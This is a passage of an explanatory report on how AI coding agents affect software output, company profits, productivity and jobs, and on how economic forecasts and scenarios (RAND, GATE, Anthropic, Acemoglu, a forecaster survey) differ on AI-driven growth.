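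The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality didn't collapse, but this measure would miss slower problems, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The researchers also regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its developers' use of it.

### From more code to more software

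Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They then compared how much the output of the two developers in each pair changed.

The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete tasks on their own. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version of a program for people to use. The last column is the sum of the other three, calculated before rounding.

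| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Developers who used all these tools would therefore write about 17 times as much code but publish only 30% more releases. The totals combine effects on different groups, including developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others who adopted agents in 2025. The release figures also leave out anyone who published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, so they miss people whom AI helped publish their first program.

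Some of the increase may reflect busy periods in which developers happen to try new tools. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted Docker, compared with 109% after they adopted interactive agents.

They explain the shrinking gains with a version of the weak-link argument, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If human effort stays the same, the standard formula with their fitted values is

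output of a stage = (0.75 x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where x is the previous stage's output and both are multiples of their original level. Starting from the 228% increase in lines of code, it gives gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the next five stages, close to the measured ones. With an unlimited amount of code, releases would still rise by only 9.4%, compared with 9.1%. In this model, extra agents that only write code add almost nothing to releases.

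Agents can help more if they can also do the later stages. Interactive agents increased files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts from code alone, which suggests they already do some of this later work. The model is simplified and has only two adjustable numbers, and Demirer and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

More releases also haven't led to more use. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month before the spring of 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together still received about the same number of ratings in their first three months. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new extensions for the Chrome browser fell, continuing an earlier decline.

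Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps have brought users little benefit, partly because the share of new iPhone apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. But the number of apps with at least ten ratings still grew if total releases rose by more than half, which they probably did. Some people may therefore have found an app that suits them better, even though total use didn't increase.

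### What companies report

*The state of AI in 2026*, a report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consulting firm McKinsey, draws on a survey of 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, the share expanding their use of agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of all respondents who said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%.

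The gap between these figures is smaller than it looks, because smaller organisations made up most of the sample and their use of agents stayed at 22%. The sample sizes imply that the share of all organisations expanding their use of agents rose by only about five percentage points. Answers to the profit question also don't reflect every improvement. A company where AI's contribution grew from 1% to 4% of profit would have answered yes both times. It also wouldn't have counted as a high performer, since that requires a contribution of at least 5%. The share of respondents in that group stayed at about 6%.

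Individual workers were more positive, with 80% saying AI had made them more productive. Nobody measured their work, and people may misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Even if the workers were right, a company gains only if its staff use the saved time for something it can sell or if it spends less on labour.

### What the national figures show

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). But one quarter is weak evidence of a trend, since growth rose from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, then fell to 0.2% by the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

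AI contributed to this growth mainly because companies spent money on it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate for the quarter, which put overall growth at 3.4%. Statisticians count a new data centre as output when a company builds it, whether or not the agents that run there later do anything useful. They subtract imported chips, which reduced the effect on growth. Consumer spending also rose quickly, partly because a rising stock market had increased the wealth of richer households.

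Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure of whether AI helps people produce more. It grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the same as the average since late 2019. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts that average at 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Productivity growth therefore picked up before companies had AI agents and has not clearly risen since. The 2.1% figure predates an upward revision to economic growth, which will probably raise it by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

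Quarterly productivity figures vary too much to show a small effect from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. For the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau first reported 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%.

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If all developers produced 30% more software of the same value, total output would rise by roughly 0.6%, or 0.3 points a year over two years, which is too little to notice in the national figures. If software output had risen by 180%, as developers' commits did, total output would have risen by roughly 3.6%, or 1.8 points a year, which would be hard to miss. The national figures are therefore evidence against the larger gain but compatible with the smaller one.

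### Jobs and pay

National totals show no sign of mass job losses. American employers had 7.5 million job openings in September 2026, and layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction in 2026. The share expecting a reduction rose to 39% in 2026.

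The share of output going to workers fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. After inflation, hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year, about half as fast as productivity. These figures would fit with the owners of AI and other capital gaining most from automation, but profits can rise for many other reasons.

National employment totals could also hide losses among particular groups. If software companies stopped hiring graduates while hospitals hired more nurses, total employment might not change. To find such an effect, economists need payroll records that show each worker's age and occupation. They also need to compare jobs that AI can do with other jobs in the same companies, because a company that is short of money may stop hiring young people for any job.

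### Why large gains become small ones

There are several possible reasons why large gains in coding have led to much smaller gains elsewhere. They predict different things.

| Explanation | What the next data should show |
|---|---|
| Few companies use agents much | Large gains in companies that do, spreading as others follow |
| Bottlenecks after the coding | Code growing faster than releases until review and testing speed up |
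| Poor coordination among agents | Less output per agent in companies that run more of them |
| Mismeasurement | More use of software, or larger savings, even if measured output doesn't rise |
| Too little time | Rising releases and profits among early adopters, even with the same models and number of agents |

Slow adoption probably explains much of AI's weak effect on the national economy. But it can't explain why developers who already use AI increase their commits so much more than their releases.

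Bottlenecks are the best-supported explanation, because both studies of programmers found that the gains shrank or work piled up at stages that still depend on people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval. Use of new apps could be flat for a different reason. If the apps are poor, better agents could improve them, but if people have no time for more apps, neither more agents nor better ones would increase total use.

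Coordination is the hardest explanation to judge, because neither study recorded how many agents each developer ran at once. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold. Agents duplicating one another's work could explain the increase, but so could developers giving them larger and harder tasks. The experiments with groups of agents suggest that poor coordination will matter more as companies run larger groups.

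Measurement errors could make AI's effect look too large or too small. Counts of commits and pull requests can exaggerate gains because they don't measure the software's quality. National statistics can miss gains when companies make software for themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Suppose a company spends $20,000 building a tool that it would otherwise have bought for $100,000. Statisticians mostly value such software at what it cost to make, so they would record less investment even if the tool were just as useful. App store data don't cover these internal tools.

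Some of the gains may also need more time. Developers at the company took about nine months of using AI to double their output. He and colleagues point out that computers, too, raised productivity only after companies had reorganised their work and trained their staff. The app store data end in spring 2026 and follow each app for only three months, so they could miss apps that improve slowly and find users later. If the gains mainly need more time, the developers who adopted agents in 2025 should publish noticeably more by 2027, even with the same models.

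Another possibility, suggested by Noah Smith, is that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns. If so, better models would add little even where review, users and time are no obstacle.

### More use or better models?

None of this evidence clearly separates the effect of using more AI from the effect of using better AI. Companies did both at once, and the two studies of programmers had conflicting results.

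He and colleagues found that output rose with the amount of AI a developer had used. Output also seemed to jump after each of three new Claude models came out, but a test using a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, showed an equally large jump. The apparent effect of new models could therefore be part of the general rise in AI use. The company's records also don't show which model a developer was using.

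Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the growth in developers' output to better models. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the tool's effect on commits stabilized while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model didn't improve, showed no later rise. If experience were the main cause, their output should have kept growing too.

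This is better evidence than a comparison of dates, but it has weaknesses. The data end about a month after Opus 4.5 came out, and the same study found that new tools often cause a burst of activity that soon fades. Autocomplete also takes less learning than an agent, and a developer can't run several copies of it on different tasks. Better models can also lead people to use more AI. Demirer and colleagues cite research in which developers using Cursor, another coding tool, sent agents 44% more messages per week after Opus 4.5 and a new OpenAI model came out. The rise in commits may therefore reflect both better models and greater use of AI.

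A company could separate the effect of more capable agents from the effect of more agents by randomly assigning some teams an older model and others a newer one. Half of each group would run one agent per developer, and the other half would run ten. This table gives invented results, in finished features per developer per month.

| | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 24 |
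| Newer model | 26 | 40 |

Here, nine extra agents add 4 features with the older model and 14 with the newer one. A single agent running the newer model also does more than ten running the older one. With results like these, the company would know that it needed better models before it could benefit much from running more agents. If the nine extra agents added 4 features with either model, the effects of adding agents and improving the model would be independent, and the company could compare the cost of each improvement separately.

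The company would have to assign whole teams rather than individual developers, because a developer with ten agents creates extra reviewing for colleagues. It should count finished features that customers use, not pull requests, which would favour whichever group wrote the most code. The experiment would probably have to last at least nine months, given how slowly output rose at the company that He and colleagues studied. Both models would be out of date by then, but the company would still learn whether better models make additional agents more useful.

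Changes in AI providers' rules could provide similar evidence without an experiment. If a provider lowers its usage limits but keeps the same model, as Anthropic did at peak hours, the change in customers' output shows how much the lost agents contributed. A new model released under the same limits is a cleaner test of capability, but only for customers who were already reaching those limits.

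## What do forecasts and economic scenarios expect?

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth rely on models and judgement because nobody can run a controlled experiment on a whole economy. The lowest of the main forecasts is less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year, and the highest is total growth of 15%. They also differ on whether AI will help people work, replace them with many ordinary agents, or do things it can't do today.

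### RAND's two worlds

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents work alone at least as well as the average person, and companies can copy them. Both worlds start from the American economy of 2025 and run until 2045. Many of the inputs are guesses, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values.

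The model uses the standard production formula, but in Agent World it adds agents to the labour force:

labour = people + ω × agents

agents = χ × computing hardware

Here ω is the number of average workers that one agent replaces, and χ is the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run. Sytsma lets ω vary from 1 to 10. An agent can work around the clock, so even one that replaces 10 workers is only a little more than twice as productive per hour as an employee. In research, one agent counts as 1 to 20 people.

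Sytsma says Agent World could include superintelligence, but in the model greater ability counts only as extra workers or researchers, so Agent World is mainly a world with more agents.

| World | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's, but a few extreme simulations raise that average. The median gap in growth is 2.6 percentage points, which would make Agent World's economy only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's after 20 years. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grows slightly faster, because Agent World has too little hardware and its agents are inefficient.

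The number of agents per unit of hardware explains more of the difference between simulations than any other input. The share of output spent on computing hardware also matters a great deal. Sytsma is very uncertain about both, so he lets the first vary a thousandfold and the second vary from 0.3% to 10%. These wide ranges partly explain why the two inputs have such large effects.

Growth also depends on the share of researchers who are agents. Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045 in simulations where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, but the advantage is small where they make up less than a quarter. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may miss most of the benefit. But the simulations with the most agents doing research are also likely to have the most computing power, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a country moved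 more agents into research without adding hardware.

Tool World's low growth is partly built into the model, because its tools raise output only by helping researchers. Software that let an accountant finish twice as many tax returns would add nothing to output in the model. The model also leaves out safety failures in Agent World and any disruption from people losing their jobs to agents. The growth gap between the two worlds is therefore probably too large, at least for the same amount of computing power.

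### GATE: dividing compute between training and running

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy with both more AI agents and more capable ones. The simulated economy invests in chips and in hardware and software research. These investments determine its effective compute, or computing power adjusted for software efficiency. The economy can use effective compute to train larger models, which can do a larger share of tasks, or to run more copies, which do more of the tasks AI can already do. Both raise output, and the economy reinvests part of the gain in AI.

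GATE has no single growth forecast, because users choose the assumptions. One of the most important is how much training AI needs before it can do every task. If the effective compute used for training grows tenfold a year, needing a thousand times as much as expected delays full automation by three years.

Users also choose how strongly tasks complement one another, and whether people who lose their jobs to AI all find other work or all leave the labour force. As in the weak-link formula, these choices should matter most when AI can do many tasks but not all of them. Other settings cover the returns to research, the cost of expanding production quickly and the physical limits of hardware.

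Investment probably happens too fast in the standard version of GATE, because a single planner knows how AI will develop and invests for everyone's benefit, whereas real companies have to guess whether a data centre will pay for itself. Users can add this uncertainty, which should slow investment. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and assumes that technology outside AI doesn't improve.

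### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September report for Anthropic, models the American economy up to the start of 2030. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, defined as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of workers. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the output figures in 2025 dollars.

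| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on tasks done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output in 2030 | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
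| Growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The 15.4% is growth over the twelve months to the start of 2030, not an average for the decade. Output is then about 40% higher than in mid-2026, or roughly 10% growth a year. At the start of 2029, output would be only about 16% above the level without AI, so about half of the gap at the start of 2030 opens in the last year. The model ends at that point, so it doesn't show whether such growth could continue.

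Financial Express reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the extreme scenario at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok and acknowledged that $44 trillion sounded far-fetched. The newspaper notes that the figure isn't a prediction, but also says that AI would do almost all knowledge work. In the technical report, AI can do about 80% of cognitive work by 2030 and actually does about half.

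These scenarios mainly assume more capable AI and wider use of it. They don't count agents, but companies need capital, such as chips and data centres, to run agents. The report therefore includes a test of how much the results depend on expanding capital quickly. This table shows output in 2030 compared with no AI.

| How easily the economy can add capital | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
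| With difficulty | +6.4% | +21.3% |
| Main assumption | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Without limit at today's rate of return | +10.0% | +43.3% |

Easier investment adds less than 4 percentage points in the substantial scenario but 22 in the extreme one. This suggests that capacity for more agents adds much more when agents can do more kinds of work. But the test can't isolate the effect of running more agents, because the model groups chips, buildings and all other equipment into one kind of capital.

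The main assumption also requires enormous investment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. By the report's own ratio of capital to output, that is an additional $65 trillion, or nearly two years of US output, almost all of it added in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that American savings would not normally provide this much capital, but argue that companies can build computing capacity quickly and raise money for it around the world. That may be true of chips, but the amount still makes the extreme scenario hard to believe by 2030.

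In other respects the model may be too cautious. It leaves out advances in robotics and assumes that better research doesn't make AI improve faster. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. More than one reviewer told Anthropic that it may be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

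Faster growth would not necessarily benefit workers. In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity (output from the same labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI changes by the average saving on each.

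He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. Another study suggested that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Early trials of AI assistants suggested that AI cuts labour costs on such tasks by about 27%. Because labour is only part of the cost, the total saving is about 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

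Acemoglu's inputs are close to those in Anthropic's modest scenario, in which people do 4% of tasks with AI and become 35% more productive at them. His 27% saving in labour costs is equivalent to a productivity gain of about 37%. Korinek and colleagues calculate that productivity rises by 0.7% in the modest scenario, almost the same as Acemoglu's result, but their scenario reaches this level by 2030, while Acemoglu allows ten years.

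Acemoglu's estimate therefore applies to AI that helps with a small part of existing work, not to a large workforce of agents or to agents with superhuman abilities. The estimate is reasonable for the AI used in the early trials. But it depends on AI's abilities and costs changing little in a decade, and the price of reaching a given level of performance has already fallen very quickly.

Acemoglu also signed "We Must Act Now", a public statement of July 2026. Someone can call for action without forecasting rapid growth, since AI could harm workers while adding only moderately to output. One example from Korinek and colleagues combines the substantial scenario's technology with more automation, no new tasks for people and capital that expands slowly. In this example, output in 2030 is 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of output.

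### What economists and other forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. They forecast American growth overall and under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030.

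In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

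Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, superforecasters 13%, and the public 18%. The table shows each group's median forecasts of annual growth.

| Group | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 | Range for rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
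| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

(The range runs from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.)

Even if AI surpasses people at most work by 2030, the typical economist expects the economy to grow only 3.5% a year two decades later. Some AI experts expect more than 10%, but no group's median forecast is close to explosive growth.

The rapid scenario describes more capable agents but doesn't specify how many of them companies run. The researchers reminded participants that regulation, social norms and technical difficulties could delay the use of AI. Each forecaster therefore had to guess how many agents there would be, what they would be used for and what might limit their use. In their overall forecasts, economists mentioned slow adoption and infrastructure shortages, and pointed out that earlier technologies took a long time to affect growth.

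Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have unusual views. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and location changed the growth forecasts little. A more basic problem is that no one has experienced an economy like the one in the rapid scenario, so historical growth rates may be a poor guide to it.

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran their answers through Anthropic's model. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 44% of all tasks by 2030, close to the 50% in the extreme scenario, but expected people to use it for only 40% of those tasks. In the model's median result, output was 8.6% higher than it would be without AI, about the same as in the substantial scenario. So even people who expect very capable AI may not expect it to transform the economy, because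 they think its use will grow more slowly than its abilities.

### Where the forecasts differ

| Exercise | Does AI work alone? | Can companies add copies? | Main bottlenecks | Adoption | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Mostly assists people | Not modelled | Few tasks worth automating | 23% of suitable tasks in ten years | 0.07 points extra a year |
| Tool World | No | No | Number of people | Only helps research | 2.0% a year |
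| Agent World | Yes | Yes, with more hardware | Hardware and harder ideas | No delays | 5.8% a year on average |
| *GATE* | On tasks it can do | Yes, with more compute | User decides | Depends on investment | Depends on settings |
| Anthropic, extreme | 90% of its work | Yes, with more capital | Physical work | 60% of what it can do | 15.4% in the final year |
| Economists, rapid scenario | Outperforms people at most tasks | Not specified | Each forecaster decides | Each forecaster decides | 3.5% a year in 2045–49 |

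Karger and colleagues also found that forecasters disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will become. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes only 5.2% of the variation to differing views about AI's capabilities. This suggests that better forecasts of benchmark scores would do little to resolve the disagreement over growth, at least among the people surveyed.

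Small disagreements about several inputs can also produce a very large disagreement about the result, because the inputs are multiplied together. In Anthropic's model, the rise in productivity is roughly the product of the labour share, the share of tasks AI can do, the share of those tasks that people use it for, and the gain on each task. (The gain is measured as a natural logarithm, so a 123% improvement counts as 0.80.) This table starts with the extreme scenario and replaces some of its inputs with modest ones.

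| Inputs | Calculation | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| All extreme | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 | 14.4% |
| Modest capability | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.80 | 5.8% |
| Modest adoption | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.80 | 4.8% |
| Modest gain per task | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.30 | 5.4% |
| All three modest | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 | 0.7% |

A forecaster who accepts Anthropic's extreme assumptions about AI's abilities but expects modest adoption would therefore predict only a third of the productivity gain. More agents wouldn't close that gap if companies had no use for them, or if law or custom kept them out of most workplaces.

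Economic data can't yet rule out any of Anthropic's three scenarios, because they all start from the same point in mid-2026, with AI used for about 1.4% of tasks. By the report's formulas, that share would reach about 1.9% by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. A careful survey of what people use AI for at work could probably detect differences this large well before they showed up in economic growth.
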